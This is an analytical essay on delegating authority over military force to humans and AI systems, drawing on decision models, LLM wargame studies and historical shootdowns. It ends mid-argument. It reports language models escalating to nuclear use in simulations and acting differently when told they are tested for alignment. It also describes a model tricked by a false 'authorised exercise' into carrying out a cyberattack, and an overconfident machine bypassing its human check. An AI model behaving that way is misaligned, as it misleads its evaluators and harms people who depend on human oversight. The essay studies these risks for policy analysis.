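Organisations can shift a threshold through paperwork alone. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who rejects a request must now sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. Press accounts mention no such requirement for approvals. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and an escalation route, and requesters must notify the secretary's office if nobody answers within 30 days.

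The default is still no approval if the official stays silent, but the official now suffers a loss d for refusing, whether or not the refusal is right. Let p be the probability that approval is the right decision, F the loss from approving wrongly and M the loss from refusing wrongly. Approving is better for the official when p > (F − d) / (F + M). If F and M are both 1, a d of 0.4 lowers the official's threshold for approving from 50% to 30%.

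The new burden on officials may be an improvement. An official who would be blamed for an unsafe jammer, but not for a drone attack it could have stopped, had too high a threshold for approval from Hegseth's point of view. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task-force spokesperson as saying that the force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". The burden could bring officials' decisions closer to what Hegseth wants, or it could make them approve equipment that he would have rejected if he had seen the test results.

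The memo concerns approvals to field and use counter-drone systems. It leaves the operational rules on their use unchanged, so an operator deciding whether to shoot has the same instructions as before. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* appears to reprint the department's announcement and lists the rules under 10 U.S.C. § 130i, a law on protecting certain US sites from drones, among those unchanged.

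Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. In it, he tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The changes Vincent describes affect only which lawyers coordinate the reviews. The copy drops references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

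If an armed force used the same pattern at a console, operators would have to write a reason for each veto but not for letting a response go ahead. Their thresholds would then fall for the same reason the officials' did, and there would be much less time to notice.

### Formal and real authority

Incentives matter less when the holder can't judge the proposal at all. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole study this problem by distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

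In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects are worth. Some projects would be disastrous, so a person who knows nothing about them prefers doing nothing to choosing at random. If the superior learns the facts, he or she picks the project that suits him or her best. If only the subordinate learns them, the superior approves the subordinate's suggestion, provided their interests overlap enough that following it is better on average than doing nothing. The subordinate has then made the decision, although the superior had the right to refuse.

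A holder of veto or trigger authority who depends on an AI's proposals is in the superior's position. Suppose an officer can form an independent view of 20% of proposals in the time available, while the software produces a usable assessment of 95%. If whether the officer can form a view is unrelated to whether the software can produce an assessment, the officer's name would be on every approval, but the officer would use their own judgement in 20% of cases, rely on the software's assessment in 76%, and have neither to go on in the other 4%.

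Aghion and Tirole also found that overloaded superiors lose real authority, because they can investigate fewer of the suggestions they receive. Faster targeting software can have this effect without anyone changing the approval rules. If the number of proposals doubles and the staff stay the same, the share the officer can investigate falls from 20% to about 10%.

In their model, checking has a drawback, because a subordinate who is often overruled has less reason to look for good projects. Software doesn't become discouraged, so this argument against close supervision does not carry over from human staff to machines. Checking a machine's proposals still takes the holder's time, however, and overlapping interests are still needed. A holder who cannot judge individual proposals will also find it hard to notice that the proposer's priorities differ from the principal's.

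### The power to write the proposal

A well-informed holder can still end up with more force than they want if someone else writes the proposal. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a referendum in which officials proposed a single budget and voters could either accept it or fall back on a fixed amount. If the fallback was low, officials who wanted high spending could get voters to accept a larger budget than the voters wanted.

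The same logic applies to a scale of force from 0 to 10. Inaction is at 0, the holder prefers 3, and the proposer prefers 10. The holder compares each proposal with inaction, which is 3 steps from the holder's preference. A proposal of 6 is also 3 steps away, so 6 is the most force the holder will accept. The proposer therefore asks for 6 and gets twice the force the holder wanted.

The proposer can get more if inaction looks worse. Suppose an enemy is about to destroy a base, and doing nothing is as bad for the holder as a point at −2 on the scale. The holder still prefers 3, but inaction is now 5 steps from that ideal, so the holder will accept anything up to 8. A proposer who exaggerates the harm of waiting can get the same result without changing the options.

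These results assume that the holder dislikes too much force exactly as much as too little, knows what each option would do, and accepts when the two choices are equally bad. They also assume that the holder sees only one proposal and cannot amend it or ask for another, and that the proposer knows what the holder prefers. If the holder's ideal is really 2.5, a proposal of 6 is worse than inaction at 0 and the holder rejects it, so a proposer who is unsure of the holder's ideal has a reason to ask for less.

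Veto authority can give the proposer more power. If the holder has time to answer, they compare the proposal with inaction. If not, the proposal goes ahead as written. A proposer that wants 10 but requests 6 ends up 4 steps short every time. If it requests 10, it ends up 10 steps short when the holder stops the response and gets what it wants otherwise. The proposer therefore does better on average by requesting 10 when the holder's chance of answering in time is below 40%.

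Adding options helps only if they come from someone with different preferences. A proposer who offers a menu of 6, 8 and 10 still gets 6. If a second proposer prefers 0, each can win only by offering a level closer to the holder's preferred 3 than the other does, so the result ends up near 3. Two proposers who both prefer 10, and care only about how much force results, have no reason to offer less than 6, so both will offer 6. Two AI systems with the same training and settings could therefore give the holder only the appearance of a choice. Rival suppliers that each gain when the holder picks their option would keep lowering their offers towards 3. A holder who has the time and knowledge to order any level of force can order 3 directly.

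### What an AI proposer's aims amount to

An AI proposer's "aims" are shorthand for the responses it tends to put forward on given evidence, since software has no fears or career concerns. Training strongly influences that tendency. If developers penalise a threat detector ten times as heavily for a missed attack as for a false alarm, a well-trained detector will raise the alarm whenever the probability of an attack, p, exceeds about 9%. Unless someone adjusts it, it will do so even for a principal whose threshold is 90%.

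A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no single number of this kind. Developers first train it to predict human writing, and most then adjust it by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Neither stage involves finding out how a particular government weighs a false response against a missed one.

The supplier's interests may also influence how the system behaves. A missed attack could end a contract, while false alarms that crews dismiss may never reach the news, so the company has a reason to make its product over-sensitive. A company that also sells interceptors earns money when crews fire them. These incentives don't establish that any company has acted on them.

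Commanders can change how the system behaves through settings and instructions, though not always in the direction they intend. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) added a president's three priorities to the briefing in a wargame played by language models: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 then fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 became less likely to choose the orders to hold fire. This may be because the models gave the most weight to protecting lives, which came first on the list.

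The way a prompt describes the situation also affects what a model proposes. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played six parties in a dispute over Greenland across 3,604 games. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level. Whoever writes the briefing can therefore influence the proposal before the holder sees it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) attributes such agents' behaviour to training data, model design, instructions and prompts together, which makes it hard to blame any one party for a bad proposal.

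### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested these tendencies mainly by having language models play governments. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated a world of eight invented nations. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight nations over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The team ran five models ten times each in three scenarios, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

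All five models escalated at the start. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02, but most of the other models' increases over the whole game were not statistically significant. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety or instruction training chose nuclear attacks 7% of the time. All five models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models.

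Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared three models with 214 national-security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models simulated teams facing the same two decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were further from the experts on this measure. All three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did, so they weren't more aggressive in every respect. The models also hardly responded to the personalities in their instructions, and teams of simulated pacifists behaved much like teams of simulated "aggressive sociopaths".

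Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight available forms of concession, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

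GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it showed restraint while its opponents escalated. With one, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne suspects that RLHF gave the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override, but he had no access to the training, and the deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than timing.

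The 95% figure partly reflects the rules. A side gained territory by choosing a higher level of force than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. Some prompts included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also built in random accidents that raised some actions above the level the model had chosen, including both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. Using nuclear weapons was often good play under these rules. The complete absence of concessions is harder to explain by the rules, because a losing side had little to gain by fighting on.

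*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used simpler questions than earlier work and repeated them many more times. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which also builds AI for the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording. Eight models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended actual use in under 2% of answers.

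That rate and Payne's 95% contradict each other less than they seem to, because each game includes many choices. An average game in his tournament had about 31, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include at least one strike. The rest of the difference could come from his rules, the models, or the way one side's escalation provokes the other.

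Jensen and colleagues also found that models often answered the same question inconsistently. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A holder can learn to discount a proposer's steady preference for force, but can't make the same correction when the recommendation may change from one run to the next.

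Telling a model that it is being tested for alignment can also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He then repeated the questions with an added sentence saying they were "tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and it fell for every model. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths were the strongest influence on 12 with it. A buyer who announces a safety test may therefore measure priorities that the model doesn't apply in use.

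A commander can't predict from these experiments how a fielded system will behave. Most tested general-purpose models in the role of a head of government, whereas an air-defence system classifies radar tracks and a targeting system ranks sites, both under settings that aren't public. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system configured with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. The experiments also had no person with trigger or veto authority over a model's choices, so they can't show how often a human would have refused a bad proposal, or accepted one because the model had left out every concession. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a language model's recommendations can depend on wording that nobody in the chain of command would regard as an order.

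### When a machine gains by leaving the decision to a human

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and fellow computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, examines whether designers could build a machine whose own objective gives it a reason to leave the final decision to a person. The machine tries to benefit a human but is unsure whether a particular action would. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

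Suppose a response is worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and the machine estimates a 60% chance that it is right. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the response is right, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the good responses and stops the bad ones. The machine does best by waiting because it is unsure, and it would gain nothing from waiting if it were already certain.

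The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. With a human who is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But if the machine is 95% confident, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5. Because the gain and the loss are the same size here, waiting is better only if the human's accuracy is higher than the machine's confidence. An overconfident machine would therefore bypass a human who could have corrected it. If a machine is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time, acting immediately is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 5. Any delay that reduces the value of a response makes waiting even less attractive.

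Differing aims cause a further problem. The game has only one human, whose interests the machine shares, but in a military system the holder and the principal may disagree. If the operator has a threshold of 0.2 and the principal has a threshold of 0.9, then at p = 0.5 the operator would allow the response and the principal would not. A machine that served the principal would therefore do better to switch itself off than to ask the operator. A machine that served the operator would ask, get permission, and carry out the response against the principal's wishes.

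## How standing rules and delegated authority fail

The principal is rarely present when an alarm sounds, so someone has to decide in advance what the holder may do. Armed forces do this through standing rules, which are written instructions about when force is allowed without a fresh order, and pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate authority in advance for stated circumstances. Both have to work long after they are written, often for a reader who is frightened or cut off.

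### What rules of engagement leave open

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where, against whom and with what weapons a force may fight. Under the US Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property under their protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. A crew can see a hostile act but must infer hostile intent from signs such as speed, heading and radio silence.

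Commanders widen or narrow these rules to suit the mission. They can declare an enemy force hostile, which means troops may fire at its members regardless of what they are doing. They can also reserve a decision for a higher headquarters, as the US Air Force did in 2003 when it took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

The US rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. Restrictive rules, which some other armed forces prefer, forbid anything they do not list. Both kinds of rule set a default for unlisted cases, much as trigger and veto authority set a default for when the human does not respond.

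Economists call an agreement that can't list every circumstance an incomplete contract. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the important question about such a contract is who has the right to decide whatever it leaves open. Under a standing rule, that is usually the person at the console. If the order is to fire on aircraft that show hostile intent, either the operator decides whether the aircraft on the screen is showing it, or the software does by drawing a red symbol.

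### Five ways a rule goes wrong

Standing rules sometimes fail because the people who wrote them did not foresee a situation, and the default then applies whether or not it suits. In 1983, US Marines in Beirut worked under rules for a peacekeeping force, and sentries at their airport barracks followed those rules and stood guard with unloaded rifles. The result was a missed response on 23 October, when a man drove a truck bomb past them and killed 241 American service members.

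Operators may also interpret a rule's terms to suit themselves, because words such as "hostile" and "imminent" can describe a range of evidence. Suppose a principal who would fire only if the chance of attack were at least 90% orders crews to fire only at a "demonstrated" threat. An operator whose own threshold is 20% can sincerely believe that a 50% chance meets that test, and the principal won't discover the disagreement until somebody fires. An operator who fears blame for firing can read the same word too narrowly.

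A standing rule can stay in force after the situation that produced it has ended, because no one has to decide to keep it. Until October 1968, years after the Soviet Union and China had become open rivals, a secret US plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear attack on both countries if an attack left the president dead or missing. The plan applied whichever country had attacked, even if the attack was conventional.

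An ordinary communications failure can activate authority meant for use after an attack. Many rules let a subordinate act alone when nobody can reach the superior, in case an enemy has destroyed the headquarters. But links also fail because of storms, broken equipment and heavy traffic. Suppose an attack cuts the link on one day in 100,000, and ordinary faults cut it on one day in 100. When the link fails, the chance that an attack caused it is only about 0.1%. A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it also makes an overloaded network more likely, so a lost link may still be poor evidence of an attack.

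The fifth failure is that two superiors give incompatible instructions. For example, a coalition commander may allow a pilot to fire in response to hostile intent, while the pilot's government allows it only after a hostile act. The pilot can obey either one and defend the choice afterwards, so the pilot sets the threshold for firing while both superiors believe they have set it.

More detailed wording fills gaps in a rule and leaves less room for interpretation, but it also makes the rule go out of date faster, since every added condition is something else that can change.

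### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described a conflict central to nuclear command, which he called the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never to go off otherwise, but measures that serve one goal tend to harm the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the president prevents a rogue launch, but it also prevents a legitimate one if the president dies before sending the code.

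Delegation gives up some of "never" to get more of "always". (Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, tackled the same problem partly by automation.) The exchange gets worse as the number of holders grows. In this invented example, each holder has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 0.1% chance per year of using the weapons wrongly, all independently:

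| Holders | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of wrongful use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

Increasing the number of holders from one to seven raises the chance that somebody can retaliate by 49 percentage points. Adding another 93 raises it by less than one point and makes wrongful use nearly 14 times as likely. This also assumes that the holders are independent, which is optimistic because the same false report could mislead many of them at once.

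### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower had to decide how much authority to delegate once Soviet forces could strike Washington before he could give an order. In the mid-1950s he approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for the air defence of US territory, and he later supported broader instructions. This account comes from papers the government declassified between 1998 and 2001, which Burr (2001) edited for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

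Eisenhower signed a general authorisation in May 1957. An earlier draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (The President and the Bomb), limited commanders to the size and number of weapons and the military targets that were "necessary". It also required them to report any use to the president immediately. Officials then spent more than two years writing detailed instructions, which Eisenhower approved in late 1959.

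Those instructions described four kinds of attack: a submarine missile attack on the United States, an attack on a major US force, a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" forces in an area abroad where a major US force was stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States. A border skirmish did not qualify, but Burr notes that, apart from a reference to missiles, the text did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc tanks had overrun US troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. His authority would have ended as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor.

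McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the rules in a 1964 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. Commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. Eisenhower had considered such use "a very much less serious matter" than other uses. After a Soviet strategic attack, a senior commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president. If that failed and the United States itself was under attack, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If only US forces overseas were under attack, commanders could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.

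A commander had to consult only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command". Under fire, he had to judge how long he could safely keep calling, although he had more reason than anyone to decide that time had run out.

According to Burr, Eisenhower had great confidence in his top commanders. But he worried about loose wording and about people lower in the chain of command. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that speed might require more delegation. That December he was concerned that commanders might pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. He evidently did not expect the text alone to settle every case, because in November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to meet the authorised commanders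 and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared instead that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict US nuclear weapons or expel US forces. Eisenhower proposed that only six or seven commanders read the instructions, and that each certify he had shown them to nobody.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, seem to have understood that lost communications are weak evidence of an attack. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that they tied one emergency provision to two conditions. Strategic Air Command had to be unable to reach them, and a nuclear attack had to have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander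 in Chief, Atlantic* adds that crews of retaliating bombers should know that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, so a mistaken order might still have been reversible. Censors removed the passages specifying what the commanders could do.

Practice may have been looser. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, lost contact with Washington for part of every day. According to Ellsberg, Felt had also passed his authority to the next level of command, whose links to his headquarters in Hawaii failed regularly. If so, a subordinate had done what Eisenhower feared, and loss of contact with Washington, one of the conditions for emergency use, occurred daily. These claims rest largely on Ellsberg's account.

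Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's arrangements, and Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that they existed. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, later said that the Clinton administration quietly withdrew them around 1993. Blair's account is hard to reconcile with *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times report in which unnamed sources said that some elements still existed.

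### The U-2 over Cuba

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, two Soviet generals ordered an air-defence unit to fire at an American U-2 spy plane. The missiles killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. That same day, officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a war.

Soviet forces in Cuba had received several instructions that week. On 22 October, in *Telegram TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, the Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), ordered their commander, General Issa Pliyev, to help repel any American landing, but without the ballistic missiles or nuclear warheads. (The title uses the two men's code names.) The historian Serhii Plokhy recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine that on the evening of 26 October, Pliyev told Moscow he would use all his air defences if American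 aircraft struck his sites, and Moscow agreed. No strike came that night, and at about eight the next morning Pliyev ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked directly.

Anderson's plane appeared about an hour later and photographed missile sites for more than an hour. Officers in the regiments demanded permission to fire. Stepan Grechko, Pliyev's deputy for air defence, feared the photographs would reach Washington within hours. Pliyev had kidney disease and was unavailable. Grechko decided to fire and told his colleague Leonid Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it."

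The generals and Khrushchev had different things to lose. Soviet troops in Cuba, possibly including Grechko, would die if the photographs helped American bombers, while Khrushchev could lose far more than a few missile sites if the shot started a war. Pliyev's position was somewhere between theirs. Michael Tougias writes in HistoryNet that Pliyev had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes and had not received it.

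Accounts differ on how clear the rule was. Plokhy writes that Moscow had explicitly forbidden its troops to fire at American planes, and that both generals knew Pliyev had banned shooting without his direct order. Tougias writes that the order was to hold fire unless under attack, and that some commanders thought this gave them leeway if they sensed an attack coming. Grigory Danilevich, a colonel at the command post that tracked the plane, later said the authorisation was not clear.

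Malinovsky's telegrams do not settle this. Less than two hours before the shootdown, Malinovsky (1962) "categorically" banned the use of nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow, but that message did not mention anti-aircraft missiles. On the evening of 28 October, Malinovsky (1962) referred to an "order not to use S-75s", the type of missile that had hit Anderson. He did not date the order, so Moscow may have issued it after the shootdown. But Grechko's remark that they would have to answer for the decision suggests he knew he was exceeding his authority.

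The type of failure depends on which account is right. If Tougias is right, the generals stretched "under attack" to include photography that might precede an attack, a reading that suited their expectation of being bombed. If Plokhy is right, there was little to interpret. Pliyev was out of reach, and Grechko treated his general responsibility for air defence as permission to make a decision Pliyev had reserved for himself. This resembles a lost-communications failure, except that no rule gave Grechko the authority when contact failed.

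There was no obvious gap, since American planes had been crossing the island all week. The two generals do not seem to have had conflicting orders either, although they may have believed Pliyev wanted what Moscow had refused. But their picture of the crisis was out of date. The next day Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging.

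Moscow's response gave later commanders little reason to be more careful. Ivanov and Malinovsky told Khrushchev that the aircraft was shot down to keep its photographs out of American hands (*Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, 1962). They did not claim self-defence or name anyone as responsible. The shootdown alarmed Khrushchev and may have made him more willing to settle, but the generals could not have counted on that.

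### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at US positions in Iraq. It put its air defences on their highest alert but kept most of its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later a short-range missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after takeoff, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's written rule was stricter than the one in Cuba. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the operator needed a command from a coordination centre to fire, and had no authority to fire if he could not contact it. The centre therefore had trigger authority, and the default was not to launch.

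In the Iranian account, the crew had moved their vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north, so every bearing was wrong by 107 degrees (105 in Iran's final report). The airliner was approaching from the southeast, where the airport was, but seemed to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator detected it at 06:13:56 local time. He reported it 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He fired after another 20 seconds without a reply, then launched a second missile 30 seconds later when the target kept flying.

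The operator probably believed that his life was in danger, since attackers usually hit air-defence units first. He had also received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles over the network that morning. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace branch of the Revolutionary Guards and had a reputation to protect, said that the operator had "10 seconds to decide" and blamed the "hasty decision of one person". The Iranian timeline gives 45 seconds from detection to launch.

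In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, a Canadian government team disputed the emphasis on one man. It noted that four flights had left the same airport after the time Iran gave for the vehicle's move. Each would have appeared on the wrong bearing, so the unit's immediate commanders very likely had several chances to notice the error. Iran said the unit was on standby until minutes before the flight departed, which the team found hard to believe of a force on its highest alert. Experts also told the team that the misalignment should not have changed how the aircraft's speed or climb appeared.

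If Iran's account is right, losing communications did not give the operator authority to fire, because the rule prohibited firing when the link was lost. He fired anyway, and nothing in the equipment stopped him, so the failure was more in enforcing the rule than in writing it.

The rule in force that morning is in some doubt. Global Affairs Canada reports Iranian statements that nobody had delegated the decision to the operator, yet concludes that Iran had "likely delegated down to a lower level authority to fire on aerial targets". Both can be true if the lower level was the command post above him. If it was the operator himself, he may have used an authority meant for American missiles to fire on an airliner that he couldn't ask anyone about. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls Iran's explanation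 plausible but says Iran supplied no evidence for it.

The safeguard for airliners also had a gap. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared the flight's departure. That clearance protected the aircraft only if the missile unit knew about it and could match it to the object on its screen. Iran has not shown that anyone passed the information on.

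### When the rule becomes code

Software that enforced the written rules would probably have prevented both shootdowns. If the launcher near Tehran had stayed locked until a fire command arrived, its operator could not have fired, however frightened. The same would have been true in Cuba if the launcher had required a code from Pliyev. Software also applies rules much faster than a person can, and it applies them the same way at every console, even when the crew has not slept.

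But somebody still has to interpret the rule. A programmer must turn "hostile intent" into measurable conditions such as speed, heading and a missing reply to an identification signal. Doing this months earlier helps because the programmer isn't afraid of dying in the next minute, but it also means the programmer can't see the case at hand. A person who meets something the rule doesn't cover may hesitate or ask, while a program sorts it into an existing category unless its designers gave it a way to report that none fits. If two superiors send incompatible orders, the program follows whatever precedence someone coded in advance.

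Applying a rule literally can be dangerous even when the rule is clear. According to Tougias, Kennedy had agreed before Anderson's flight that American aircraft would destroy any missile site that shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended doing so within two hours. When Anderson's U-2 was shot down, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured retaliation. But Kennedy had kept the final approval for himself, and he decided to give Khrushchev another chance to reach an agreement.

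A program following the same rule would have attacked, because the rule's only condition had been met. It would have killed Soviet troops in response to a shot that Moscow had not ordered. Kennedy could interpret the plan in light of its purpose, which was to answer a deliberate Soviet escalation, and he had reason to doubt that the shot was one.

However, Grechko also acted on a purpose. He could reasonably have thought that his mission was to protect the missile sites, and that letting the photographs escape would defeat it. Reading a rule by its purpose helps only if the reader knows the principal's purpose and enough about the wider situation. Eisenhower told Gates to meet the authorised commanders so that they would understand his purpose. Grechko didn't know enough about the wider situation, because nobody had told him that a settlement was near.

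Units that run the same software also share its flaws. Iran reportedly had 29 launchers of this type in 2018, and only one is known to have fired at PS752. Suppose 30 launchers each track a different airliner, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking its airliner for a missile. If the errors are independent, there is a 26% chance of at least one shootdown but under a 4% chance of two or more. If all 30 have the same software flaw and the same conditions trigger it in all of them at once, there is a 99% chance that none fire and a 1% chance that all 30 do. The average number of airliners lost is 0.3 in both cases, but a government may be able to explain one shootdown as an accident, while 30 at once would look like a campaign. Shared code does allow one update to correct every unit, provided somebody finds the flaw first.

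A language model might be able to apply a rule by its purpose, but an enemy could then supply a false purpose. Burak Oktenli's Modern War Institute article describes a cyberattack on about 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the attack. Oktenli adds that an AI agent can assemble a harmful operation from steps that each look permissible, so a rule applied to one step at a time may miss it.

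Oktenli proposes a separate mechanism, outside the model, that checks authority when the system is about to act. It would require a person's explicit approval for a strike that could do irreversible harm, but the system could reposition itself or collect sensor data without approval. An enemy who deceived the model would still have to get past this check. But the mechanism would also apply a coded rule, so it could confirm that a commander had approved a type of action, but not that the commander would want it in this case. Oktenli's article is a commentary and reports no test of the mechanism.

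### When delegation is worth the risk

Delegation has advantages despite these failures. A local commander may know things that would take too long to explain to a distant headquarters. A crew facing a missile has no time to ask for permission. A force that depends on one command post may also invite an attack on it, since destroying that post would paralyse the whole force.

Whether these advantages outweigh the risk depends on how far the holder's priorities differ from the principal's. Suppose headquarters is out of reach, the principal considers a false response nine times as bad as a missed one (F = 9, M = 1), and the operator fires whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 20%. Some alarms are clear, with a 98% chance of being real, and others are ambiguous, with a 50% chance.

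The operator never fires without delegated authority and fires at every alarm with it. Delegation therefore lowers the principal's expected loss on a clear alarm from 0.98 to 0.18, a reduction of 0.8, but raises it on an ambiguous alarm from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. Delegating to this operator reduces the overall expected loss only if clear alarms outnumber ambiguous ones by more than five to one. An operator who shared the principal's threshold would fire only at clear alarms, and delegation would then be better whatever the mix.

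If the principal can't find such an operator, granting narrower authority can partly compensate. The authority could apply only to attacks that an independent procedure has confirmed, which would exclude many ambiguous alarms. It could also apply only where a mistake would do limited damage. Eisenhower tried to limit it this way by giving commanders the most freedom over the high seas and in the upper atmosphere. These limits depend on enforcement. Iran's rule denied the operator any authority when out of contact, and Eisenhower didn't want authority passed to lower commanders without his approval. If the Iranian report and Ellsberg are right, neither restriction was followed.

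## Whether a human veto weakens a deterrent

Eisenhower delegated authority so that a Soviet strike on Washington could not prevent retaliation. Some strategists have considered removing people from the final decision. They reason that a rival would fear a machine more than a person it expects to hesitate. If so, a human veto could make a deliberate attack more likely, even though it prevents accidental war.

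### The argument for removing the human

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A threat of retaliation deters a rival only if the rival believes it.
2. Retaliation can't undo an attack, so a person who has just survived one may see nothing to gain by retaliating.
3. The rival knows this and therefore doubts the threat.
4. A machine that retaliates without asking anyone removes the doubt.
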